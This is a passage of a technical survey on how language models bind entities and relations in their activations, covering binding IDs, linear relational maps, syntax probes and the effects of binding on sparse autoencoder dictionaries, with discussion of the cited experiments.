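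Attention also did not always predict the answer. Changing only the keys of the boxes moved attention towards the wrong ID in three of the four models, but hardly changed the output in any of them. Changing only the keys of the objects had a much larger effect on the output in Gemma-9B and both Llama models.

Each question in these experiments depended on a single swap. Suppose a second instruction swaps S and T. To find what is in T, a model that works out the swaps only after reading the question must go backwards. T's item came from S, and S's item had come from R, so the answer is the rabbit. Each step depends on the one before, and the model has a limited number of layers to perform them. Some experiments added more boxes and an irrelevant swap, with consistent results, but a chain of relevant swaps would be a harder test. The task also did not involve adding or removing objects.

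### From templates to natural text

All of these circuits were found using short, regular prompts, and experiments have relaxed this regularity one step at a time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group in a list one of 12 phrasings, such as "was left in" or "ended up in", and found the same mixture of mechanisms. They also inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups. The mixture stayed much the same even when the prompt was ten times longer, but with more filler the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

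The filler sentences deliberately contained nothing to keep track of, whereas ordinary prose mentions people and objects throughout, refers to them with pronouns, and returns to them later. Each name in the lists also appeared in only one group. If a name appeared in several groups, a search for it would match all of them. The index grid could separate those matches, but none of these experiments connects the grid to a retrieval circuit.

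It is also unclear how a model assigns the numbers. The pseudocode for lookbacks begins by giving each character, object and drink its place in the order. That order is easy to define when every sentence introduces one of each. In a novel, a character may appear under a surname, a first name and a nickname, and the model would have to link those names to one person before it could number the characters.

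The experiments are more informative about how models succeed than how they fail, because Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. They built their own set of stories because most existing tests of reasoning about beliefs were too hard for the models to pass reliably. Even on these stories, only three of the fifteen models they tried scored above 80% both with and without the statements about who could see whom. They report finding the same mechanism in BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories.

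## Relations as differences and linear maps between token vectors

Tags and pointers connect two tokens through matching labels. The geometric relationship between the tokens' content vectors can also connect them. If every country's vector differs from its capital's in the same way, a network can compute one from the other with a fixed operation.

### Constant offsets

The simplest fixed operation is to add a vector. Researchers tested word embeddings for this with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The solver computes v_b − v_a + v_c and answers with the word whose vector is most similar to the result. The best-known example is

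v_king − v_man + v_woman ≈ v_queen

The arithmetic is exact if each vector is a sum of parts, such as "royal" plus "male" for "king", and it would also work for sums of role-filler bindings.

The difference between two word vectors shows which way a relation runs, because swapping the words reverses the vector. Adding the vectors or multiplying them entry by entry loses this information, since the result is the same in either order. Hakami and Bollegala (2017) compared these operations on five sets of analogy questions in *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words* and found that the difference did best. They also cite earlier work which found that differences captured grammatical relations more accurately than semantic ones.

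The usual scoring overstated how well the arithmetic worked, because it excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose "queen" lies three units from "king", and "woman" lies one unit from "man" in the same direction. Then "king" − "man" + "woman" lands one unit from "king" and two from "queen". The nearest word is "king", but the scoring excludes it and counts "queen" as the correct answer. Choosing the closest neighbour of "king", without using "man" or "woman" at all, might well give the same answer. A fair test has to allow the question's own words as answers and compare the arithmetic with this shortcut.

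Constant offsets also cannot represent every relation exactly. If adding r takes each city to its country, then Paris + r and Lyon + r must both equal France, so Paris and Lyon must have the same vector. For a symmetric relation such as "is married to", adding r twice must return to the starting vector, so r must be zero.

### From offsets to linear maps

In 2000, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, in which each relation has its own matrix. With a constant vector, which later work added, the relation between two token vectors becomes

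t_i ≈ A t_j + b

If A is the identity matrix, the map just adds a constant offset. Otherwise A can discard whatever distinguishes Paris from Lyon and send both to France. Additive matrix binding also multiplies an item by a matrix, but to store the item in a slot of another vector. The output of the relation's map has to match the related item's own vector.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside trained models. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the vector at the last token of the name, taken from an intermediate layer. Let o be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function F that takes s to o. Near any one subject s₀, the function is roughly

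F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of o for a small change in each entry of s. Averaging over eight example subjects gives the map:

W = mean(Jᵢ), b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The method uses the model's own derivatives and needs no training. W underestimates how much the output changes, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to layer normalisation, so they multiply W by a constant β. The prediction for a new subject s is βWs + b.

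They measured two things. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same token. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model say "guitar" instead of "trumpet", they take o′, the output for a guitarist, and compute the change that the subject's vector needs:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they use an approximate inverse that keeps only the most important directions of W. The edit succeeds if adding Δs to s makes "guitar" the model's top prediction.

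The dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including common knowledge ("bananas are yellow"), word relations and gender stereotypes. The main model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the tests used only the facts it answered correctly, about half of the total. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for most subjects. A constant offset did worse, as did a map applied to the subject's starting embedding. The latter result suggests that the early layers must first add information about the subject.

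For almost every relation, the causality score was higher than the faithfulness score, perhaps because an edit can succeed by pushing the output in roughly the right direction. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers chose the layer and other settings to maximise causality, but agreed less well when the researchers maximised faithfulness instead.

The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method reached a faithfulness above 6%. The relations that failed most often had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to encode so many possible answers linearly at a single layer.

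*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains a linear probe for each relation on 80% of the subjects and tests it on the rest. Each probe predicts the object's output embedding, the vector that the model uses to score that word as a possible next token. The probes succeeded, especially from the middle and late layers, although the Jacobian method had found no linear encoding of these embeddings. A trained probe can use any linear map from the subject to the answer, whereas a Jacobian approximates the computation that the model performs. The CEO result is therefore good evidence that the model's computation is far from linear, but weaker evidence that the company's vector lacks a linear encoding of the name.

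### Separate relations or shared properties

A map for "capital of" could produce France from Paris either by representing that relation or by just identifying the country associated with Paris. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They trained their maps instead of using Jacobians, and scored the predictions against the correct answers rather than the model's own answers.

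Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the map trained on them. The maps for country relations formed another interchangeable group. Some overlaps came from spelling. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "tallest" often begins with the same token as "tall". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as "country" or "gender" rather than encode separate relations. The same groups of related maps appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

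High scores on the gender relations mean less because there are so few possible answers that they are easy to guess. The overlaps are clearest in an extended set of 79 relations that the researchers designed to share properties, but in the original set of 47, most maps worked best on their own relation.

Christ and colleagues also compressed the 47 separate relation matrices, which have 788 million entries, by training a single three-way table of numbers in their place. Multiplying the table by a vector for a relation produces that relation's matrix, which is the same construction as A_r = Σₚ r[p]Wₚ in the tensor product scheme. With under a million parameters, the table did better than the Jacobian maps. On unseen subjects in the extended set, though, it scored only 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

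If the matrices shared a systematic structure, the table should also produce maps for relations outside its training set. With ordinary relations, it succeeded only when the training set contained a nearly interchangeable relation. With arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", it scored 0.96 on average for held-out relations. The construction can therefore generalise when the relations form a regular family, which relations such as "plays the instrument" and "has CEO" do not.

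Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, located the relation more precisely by splitting the map into its two terms, βWs and the constant b. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they swapped the βWs terms between the "capital" and "largest city" maps. They did the same with the "plays sport" and "plays position" maps for 24 athletes. The last two columns of the table show the results when βWs is replaced with a term computed from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", and when it is left out.

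| Relation | Its own βWs | βWs from the other relation | Neutral prompt | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the matrix for "largest city" and the constant for "capital", the map still produced 12 correct capitals, as many as the unaltered map. The constant seems to determine which relation the map computes, while the matrix mostly brings out what the model associates with the country. This supports Christ and colleagues' view of the matrices, but the complete map does distinguish the two relations. The samples are small, and even the unaltered map produced only 12 of the 22 capitals.

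If the matrix mostly brings out associations, a relation should be easy to decode linearly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on 28 relations by computing average Jacobians with the neutral prompt and checking how highly they ranked the model's eventual answer. In OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.77 with the faithfulness of the fitted maps, although it used no information about the relation. The correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 across seven models. In Qwen3 8B, the simpler method of applying the model's output layer directly to the subject's vector predicted faithfulness better.

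Faithfulness also depends on the number of possible answers. A map can give a name's gender faithfully, even though people aren't known for the gender of their names, because it only has to choose between two answers. Maps for a person's father or mother and for a company's CEO did worse than the neutral prompt predicted. Rohweder and colleagues also cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that maps are more faithful when subjects and objects often appear together in the training data.

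Hernandez et al. and Rohweder et al. both scored only the first token of each answer, which inflates some results. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map counted as faithful if it produced the same token. Names also cause problems. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the neutral prompt's top association was the start of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing work.

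A relation's wording also affects how well a linear map fits it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, using only the vector for that sentence. They measured the gap between the probe's answer probabilities and the model's with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. For a question about tense, the gap was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. The fit also varied between layers and when they rephrased the question, so calling a relation linear without naming the model, layer and prompt would be misleading.

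### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

Most of these maps extract facts that the model learned in training. When France appears in a prompt, the early layers can add "Paris" to its vector even if the prompt contains nothing about capitals. But the fact in "Alice lives in Paris" comes from the prompt, so a fixed map for "lives in" would have to take Alice to Paris in this prompt and to Rome in another. This would work only if her vector differed between the prompts, and it can't differ at her first mention because the model computes that vector before it processes the city. Her vector at a later mention could include the city, but Feng and Steinhardt's experiments suggest that models can instead leave the city on its own token and find it through a matching tag.

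Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on prompts that contradicted its stored facts. Each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time for the model to complete. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The stored fact was evidently still present at the subject's token, while the model took its answer from the text through some other mechanism. A map fitted to stored facts may be the wrong tool for reading facts stated in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't rule out a linear encoding of those.

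### Syntax trees as distances

Grammar is a better test of relations that exist only in the current text, because no stored fact makes "cats" the subject of "chase" in "cats chase dogs". In a dependency tree, each word except the root connects to the word it depends on, called its head. In this sentence, "chase" is the root, and "cats" and "dogs" both depend on it.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe and used it on BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in missing words. The probe is a single matrix B, trained so that for every pair of words

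‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of edges between words i and j in the tree

where hᵢ is the vector for word i. The use of squared distance looks arbitrary, but there is a simple layout in which it is exactly right. Give each edge of the tree its own vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the edges on its path from the root. When one word's position is subtracted from another's, any edges that their paths share cancel. What remains is each edge on the path between the two words, once, with a plus or minus sign. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of this difference is the number of edges.

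For "cats chase dogs", "chase" is at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1). The squared distance from the verb to either noun is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 1² + (−1)² = 2. These match the distances in the tree.

Ordinary distance would not work in general. If "today" were added as a third word that depends on the verb, each of the three words would have to lie one unit from "chase" and two units from each of the others. This is impossible, because two words that are each one unit from the verb can be two units apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three words cannot all be opposite one another.

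The derivation shows that a suitable layout exists for any tree, given enough dimensions, but whether a trained model approximates it has to be tested. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on a version of BERT that had learned from text in 104 languages. They rebuilt each sentence's tree by connecting the words that the probe placed closest together. Over eleven languages, this recovered 76.8% of the edges on average, compared with 52.9% for the same network with untrained attention layers and 47.9% for linking each word to the next. A probe trained on ten of the languages recovered 70.4% of the edges in the eleventh. Performance was best around the seventh or eighth of twelve layers, and did not improve when the probe was allowed more than 64 to 128 of the model's 768 dimensions.

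### Directions for subject and object

These distances cannot show who chases whom, because "dogs chase cats" has the same three distances as "cats chase dogs". The structural probe therefore loses the same information as a plain sum of word vectors. One solution is to give every subject edge one direction, e_subject, and every object edge another, e_object. The offset from "chase" to "cats" is then e_object in "dogs chase cats" and e_subject in "cats chase dogs".

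Chi and colleagues found signs of this when they subtracted each word's projected vector from that of its head. The differences clustered by type of dependency, even though the probe had been trained only on distances. Subjects in English and French fell into similar clusters. Searching token differences for "relation features", as Wattenberg and Viégas propose, would be a way to look for such directions without a parsed corpus.

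Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe for direction as well as distance. Training pushes their Polar Probe to make edges of the same type parallel and edges of different types perpendicular. The sign of the difference then shows which word is the head. Two edges of the same type were more closely aligned than two of different types in 95% of comparisons with the Polar Probe, 74% with the structural probe and 80% with the raw activations, where chance is 50%. They think the raw activations did this well partly because words of the same class lie close together, so the difference between any noun and any verb gives some information about how they relate. Word class would not separate subjects from objects, which are both usually nouns, but subject and object edges point in clearly different directions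 in the Polar Probe's space.

The probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B when an edge counted as correct only if both its type and its direction were right. BERT may do better because its vector for each word can draw on the words on both sides, whereas the Llama and Mistral models compute the vector for "cats" without the verb that follows it. Diego-Simón and colleagues also added and removed nested clauses in 100 sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The vectors for the words of the main clause stayed in almost the same arrangement.

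The two goals of the Polar Probe are not fully compatible. In "big grey elephants", both adjectives depend on the noun in the same way. If their edges have the same direction and length, the adjectives occupy the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree. In "friends of neighbours of teachers", two edges of the same type follow one another. If both point in the same direction, the squared distance between "friends" and "teachers" is 4 instead of 2. A network must therefore either follow this scheme only approximately or vary the directions within each type.

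All of this evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that the models use the information. The Llama and Mistral models date from 2023, and later models could differ, though Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the code became more precise in the newer models they compared.

### Chains of relations

If a fixed displacement leads from one item to a related one, two displacements in a row should give a third relation. On a map, one step east and one step north make one diagonal step north-east. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, worked out when a network that learns displacements will discover such laws. The model gives each entity a a position x_a and each relation a displacement r. For every fact "a stands in relation r to b", training reduces the error

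x_a + r − x_b

The law r_east + r_north = r_diagonal is not built in. Suppose, however, that the training facts place b east of a, c north of b, and c diagonally from a. Adding the first two errors and subtracting the third gives

(x_a + r_east − x_b) + (x_b + r_north − x_c) − (x_a + r_diagonal − x_c) = r_east + r_north − r_diagonal

All the positions cancel. If the network fits these three facts exactly, the law must hold everywhere, including for places with no diagonal fact in training. But if no east-then-north path in the training data joins the same two places as a diagonal fact, r_diagonal can fit all the diagonal facts and still break the law. In general, training determines a law only if the law is a weighted sum of the training equations.

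Rydel tested this by training networks on facts that left a law undetermined and then adding one fact that completed a triangle. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with one layer answered 77.4% of the unseen compositions correctly, and those with two or three layers answered all of them. Networks trained further without the new fact stayed at 10.9% or below. In another experiment, two grids shared the same relations but no entities. Adding one fact that connected the grids raised the number of correct comparisons between them from about 1 to between 78 and 80 out of 80. In 468 of the 600 runs, the network lost at least one earlier fact while learning the connection, but it relearned the lost facts in all but one run.

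A network can take a long time to learn a law even when the training facts determine it. In one-layer networks, the law's error is a sum of components that shrink as e^(−λt/τ), where t is training time, τ is a constant and λ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that component. Sixteen laws with different amounts of supporting evidence emerged at median times of 4,000 to 21,438 passes. A network that fails at a composition may therefore need more training on the same data, or it may need a fact that the data lacks.

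These results come from networks with no nonlinear steps, 16-dimensional vectors and artificial worlds in which every law is a sum. Many ordinary relations do not behave this way. Your mother's brother is your uncle, but your brother's mother is your own mother, and adding displacements for "mother" and "brother" would give the same point in either order. Linear maps avoid this problem, since A₂(A₁t + b₁) + b₂ generally changes when the two maps are swapped. However, the maps that Hernandez and colleagues estimated take a vector from a middle layer and return one from the final layer, so the output of one cannot simply be used as the input to the next.

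## What binding does to dictionaries of features

An SAE describes each activation as a sum of dictionary vectors, and researchers usually read each vector as one concept. Binding can break that correspondence. If a network multiplies its "duck" vector by one matrix when the duck is on top and by another when it is underneath, its activations contain two duck vectors, and nothing in the SAE's training connects them. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted that binding could produce dictionaries with many entries for one concept and leave some information that no entry captures. The predictions follow from fairly simple mathematics, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

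### Echo features

In the simplest form of additive matrix binding, z = x + Ay, the first item stays unchanged and a matrix A marks the second. Wattenberg and Viégas consider an idealised case with m features, each of which appears in x with probability 1/m and, independently, in y with the same probability. An SAE trained on x alone should recover the m feature vectors. Written out in full, the combined vector is

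z = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Avᵢ)

If A is a random orthogonal matrix, each Avᵢ is nearly perpendicular to all the original feature vectors. The activations are then sparse sums of 2m apparently unrelated vectors, and a good SAE should find all 2m of them. v_duck and Av_duck are echo features, meaning two dictionary entries for one concept. With k slots, the dictionary has km entries, and a tree needs a separate set of m entries for every position. A full binary tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, so 10,000 concepts would give 80,000 entries.

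A real dictionary would be less regular. If A is close to the identity, v_duck and its echo Av_duck nearly coincide, and the SAE may learn only one of them. If A has low rank, as an attention head's matrix does, some echoes will be too short to detect. The SAE may also learn no echo for a concept that rarely appears in a slot, so the dictionary could lack some echoes even if the network's binding is perfectly regular.

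Echo features are easy to mistake for atomic pair features in an SAE's dictionary. A dictionary with entries for "duck on top" and "duck underneath" looks the same whether the network learned the two separately or produced one from the other with a shared matrix, so systematic binding can look like memorisation.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one linear transformation that pairs up many duplicates. The test has to be stricter than it sounds, because in 4,096 dimensions some matrix will send any 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any targets whatever. Matching 1,000 pairs would prove nothing unless the matrix also predicted the partners of features left out of the fit. If A is orthogonal, there is a check that needs no fitting:

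⟨Avᵢ, Avⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

The feature vectors for duck and goose should be as similar in one slot as in the other. Neither kind of test appears to have been published for an SAE's dictionary. The closest evidence comes from Bogdan and Lindsey's probes, which suggest that the slots for the current and previous character are not rotated copies of each other, though a matrix other than a rotation could map one to the other.

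### A vector for every pair

Multiplicative binding could enlarge the dictionary much more. Suppose a network forms the outer product of x and y and compresses it to n entries with a linear map π. Then

r = π(xyᵀ) = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ), summing over all i and j

Binding gives every ordered pair of features its own vector, so m features can produce m² vectors. With 10,000 features, there are 10⁸ ordered pairs, and a dictionary of 16,384 entries could hold about one in 6,100 of them.

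Most of the pairs would also be too rare to learn. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 1,000 coincide once in a million tokens, which gives 500 examples in 500 million tokens of training text. If each is active on one token in 100,000, they coincide once in ten billion tokens, and the same text would probably contain no examples. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine an SAE with features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but not for "inspiring architecture". They call such undetected information dark matter.

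Experiments on artificial data support the concern about rare features, though they were not specifically about pairs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on vectors built from known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, the best design recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all from the most frequent. In an easier setting, a BatchTopK SAE reconstructed the data well but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9%.

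Features in real text are not independent, so a dictionary may have an entry for a familiar combination like "dog eats biscuit" but not for "biscuit eats dog". The dictionary would then be least complete for surprising arrangements, where the model cannot rely on what usually happens.

Binding also reduces sparsity. If x and y each have ten active features, their outer product has 100 active pairs. Treating the compressed pair vectors as random in 4,096 dimensions gives noise of about √(100/4096) ≈ 0.16 in each reading. A cutoff of 0.5 would then falsely detect roughly 69,000 of the 10⁸ possible pairs. A network that checks only a few particular pairs could tolerate this noise, but an SAE that tried to list every pair could not.

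### Tags and token differences

An SAE learns vectors that recur across prompts, so it may not find a stable vector for a binding ID. Wattenberg and Viégas reasoned that binding IDs only have to differ from one another within a prompt, so a model could in principle use effectively random ones for each prompt.

Later experiments make this extreme case unlikely for short lists. Feng and Steinhardt's method of averaging over many prompts works only if the tags stay much the same from prompt to prompt. An SAE could therefore learn an entry for "second entity" that fires on people, boxes and colours, and someone labelling entries by topic might well discard it. In a long list, where the vectors for neighbouring positions overlap, the SAE might cover the middle with a few broad entries or with one entry whose strength changes along the list. No published experiment seems to have examined what an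 SAE does with a known set of tags.

Relations encoded as differences between token vectors raise another problem, because an ordinary SAE sees one token at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed training dictionaries on the differences themselves. If the offset from "chase" to "cats" contains a direction for "subject", the difference between the two tokens is roughly

v_cats − v_chase + e_subject

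The differences still contain the words' own content. SAEs use only non-negative coefficients, so the dictionary needs separate entries for +v_chase and −v_chase, in addition to e_subject. A 100-word passage has 9,900 ordered word pairs but only 99 edges in its dependency tree, so most differences would be between words with no direct grammatical relation.

No one appears to have tested this proposal directly either. The closest work is *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025), which learned a dictionary from the token vectors of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model. The ten entries with the clearest labels each specialised in one dependency relation, with confidence of up to 92%. But the method was supervised, and it used single tokens, where a noun's vector may record that the noun is a subject without identifying the verb.

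### Predicting and controlling

Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas cite four reports of this gap from 2023 and 2024. To show how binding could cause it, they imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v represent toxic content. The vector for a toxic word then contains v, and the vector for the next word contains Av. If the prompt ends with a neutral function word right after the toxic one, a probe trained on last tokens will find Av.

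The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a later layer computes the toxicity of the next word as

2⟨x, v⟩ + 0.5⟨x, Av⟩

where v and Av are perpendicular. A token with one unit of each gives an output of 2.5. Removing Av, the direction that the probe found, reduces this only to 2.0, while removing v reduces it to 0.5. The table compares four directions, each scaled to length one. The second column is the reading from a neutral last token that contains one unit of Av, and the third is the drop in output from subtracting one unit of the direction.

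| Direction | Reading at the neutral token | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2.00 |
| Av | 1 | 0.50 |
| v + Av | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 2v + 0.5Av | 0.24 | 2.06 |

The direction v is useless for prediction at the neutral token but almost the best direction for control. A probe trained on many kinds of token might find v + Av, which works reasonably well for both prediction and control. Someone using "toxicity" vectors from an SAE's dictionary would have to find the right mixture by experiment.

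Echoes are only one possible cause. A probe can also pick up something that accompanies toxicity in the training examples but has no effect on the output, as Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to identify v and Av in a real model, then remove each alone and both together. No one seems to have done this. Bogdan and Lindsey's model comes close to a real example, since for some questions it did not use the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens. But the copy it did use was on another token, not in another direction of the same vector.

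### Early hints and feature splitting

Two early SAE studies found features that look like products of binding. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found no general feature for English prepositions in a small language model, but did find one for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who reported a large set of "induction features", which correspond to predicted next tokens, in the outputs of attention layers.

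The preposition features have a simpler explanation. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Suppose a network represents each object by adding one of ten colour vectors to one of ten shape vectors, with no binding. A dictionary of 20 entries reconstructs every object with two active entries. A dictionary of 100 entries, one for each combination, reconstructs them equally well with only one. Sparsity therefore favours "red triangle" over separate entries for "red" and "triangle", as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that the related problem of feature splitting, where general concepts break up into narrower ones, gets worse as SAEs grow.

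The geometry of the entries could show which explanation is right. If "preposition in science" is v_preposition + v_science, it shares a component with "preposition in poetry", and the two entries should have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If the network instead multiplies features and compresses the result with something like a random projection, the cosine similarity should be close to the product of the separate similarities. The similarity is 1 for preposition with preposition and about 0 for science with poetry, so the two entries should be nearly perpendicular.

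The limited evidence favours sums in many cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) trained "meta-SAEs" on the dictionary vectors of other SAEs and found that entries in larger dictionaries often decompose into combinations of entries from a smaller one, as composite entries built by addition would. However, the method would miss echo features, because Av_duck has almost no component along v_duck and so would look like an independent concept.

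Induction features may not be duplicates. "This token is duck" and "the next token will be duck" are different facts about the same word, and a model has to represent both. Induction features would count as echoes only if a single linear map connected the current-token features to the next-token features across many words.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a system for labelling features. When a feature is most active on a function word, the system names it after a content word up to seven tokens away, looking forwards from articles and backwards from a possessive "'s". A feature on "'s" that represents the preceding noun could be an echo created by attention, while a feature on "the" that represents the following noun is more likely a prediction. The system names both after content words by design, so its labels are weak evidence for echoes.

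### Adding adjectives to a noun

If a representation is a bag of features, adding a compatible property should activate new dictionary entries and leave the old ones active. Researchers can test this without knowing what any entry means. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first tested it on artificial vectors built by adding feature directions from a known set of 70. They compared the entries active when two features appeared together with the union of those active for each feature alone. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the two sets largely agreed.

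They then tested phrases in real models, mainly Gemma 3 270M with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries. They placed nouns in the sentence "This is a [noun]" and added up to five adjectives for colour, size, condition and so on, making 200 sequences. For each phrase, they measured the fraction of entries active on the bare noun that had switched off. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the bag of features predicts a low fraction. An SAE that always keeps a fixed number of entries active cannot meet this prediction, since a new entry must displace an old one.

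Bolik and colleagues report that the active entries changed substantially more than people would say the concept had. They conclude that SAE features do not combine as a simple bag outside idealised settings.

This is evidence against the bag of features, but it does not support additive matrix binding. If attention copies "yellow" into a slot on the noun's token, the result is v_shovel + Av_yellow, which still contains the original shovel vector. Multiplicative binding could make entries disappear, because a vector for the pair would replace the separate features. Entries could also disappear if the dictionary learned a composite entry for "yellow shovel" purely for sparsity, or if interference pushed weak entries below their activation threshold. The noun also keeps the same grammatical role throughout the test, so the test cannot show whether the dictionary has separate entries for different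 roles.

Both the artificial experiment and the setup in which SAEs succeeded used plain addition. Wattenberg and Viégas had called for generating vectors as x + Ay or as compressed outer products and training SAEs on them. No published experiment of this kind turned up, so the prediction of 2m entries remains unconfirmed even under the conditions assumed in deriving it.

### Building a dictionary from roles and fillers

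Zhang and McCoy approached the problem from the other side. They started with a tensor product representation that they had already fitted to a model's activations and worked out what SAE it implies. Each entry of that SAE detects one filler in one role. To detect filler f in role j, it undoes the fitted linear transformation to recover an approximate table T from the activation h, unbinds the role, and compares the result with f:

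score = fᵀTuⱼ, where vec(T) ≈ W⁺(h − b)

Here uⱼ is the role's unbinding vector and W⁺ is a stabilised approximate inverse of W. All these steps are linear, so they combine into a single row of an ordinary SAE encoder. The SAE then sets negative scores to zero. The decoder is the approximate inverse of the whole encoder. For sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", the dictionary has 159 entries, with 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs. The subject and object entries for the same occupation are echo features by construction.

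Zhang and McCoy compared this SAE with two trained ones: an ordinary top-k SAE, which keeps only the k most active entries, and a supervised SAE with 159 entries, each trained to match a known role-filler pair. They measured reconstruction with R². They defined "quality" as the probability that an entry is more active on a random sentence containing its concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%. For the top-k SAE, they first assigned each entry the concept it matched best. The first three models in the table produce sentence embeddings. The last three are language models, whose activations they took from the final full stop. Each cell gives R², then quality.

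| Model | Top-k SAE | Supervised SAE | Built from the tensor product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980, 72.5% | 0.968, 99.99% | 0.929, 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989, 92.6% | 0.987, 97.3% | 0.968, 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979, 80.8% | 0.965, 99.4% | 0.916, 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.1% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.993, 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984, 94.0% | 0.989, 99.9% | 0.982, 99.3% |
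| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.9% | 0.991, 99.5% | 0.985, 99.9% |

The constructed SAE reconstructs the activations almost as well as the trained ones, and on Qwen3-8B it does better than the top-k SAE. Zhang and McCoy take this to show that role-filler structure can explain why SAEs work on these models.

The comparison is weaker evidence about whether trained SAEs contain echo features. An entry that responds equally to "actor" as subject or object would score about 99.4% as a detector for "actor as subject", well above every top-k SAE in the table. Sentences with the actor as object are only one in 77 of the negative examples, and the measure counts their ties with the positive examples as half right. A score of 94% or 98% therefore cannot show that an entry is specific to subjects. A better test would be to reverse the sentences and check which entries change.

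The top-k SAEs for the language models also had between 1,024 and 4,096 entries for 159 concepts, and they kept 64 or 128 active although the sentences differed in only three words. With that much spare capacity, an SAE could produce many entries for one concept even if the model did no binding.

Good reconstruction also does not show that each activation is a sum of fixed contributions from the subject, verb and object. The fitted tensor product, whose only input is the words, explained 64–74% of the variance in the three language models. The SAE built from it explained 98–99% because it receives the activation and can describe it with 159 adjustable strengths. The three words fully determine each activation, and the fitted formula could reproduce any sum of their separate contributions. Most of the missing 26–36% must therefore come from combinations of words, unless the fitting fell well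 short of the best sum. An SAE can represent these effects by varying how strongly its entries activate, so someone who reads the entries only as present or absent would miss them.

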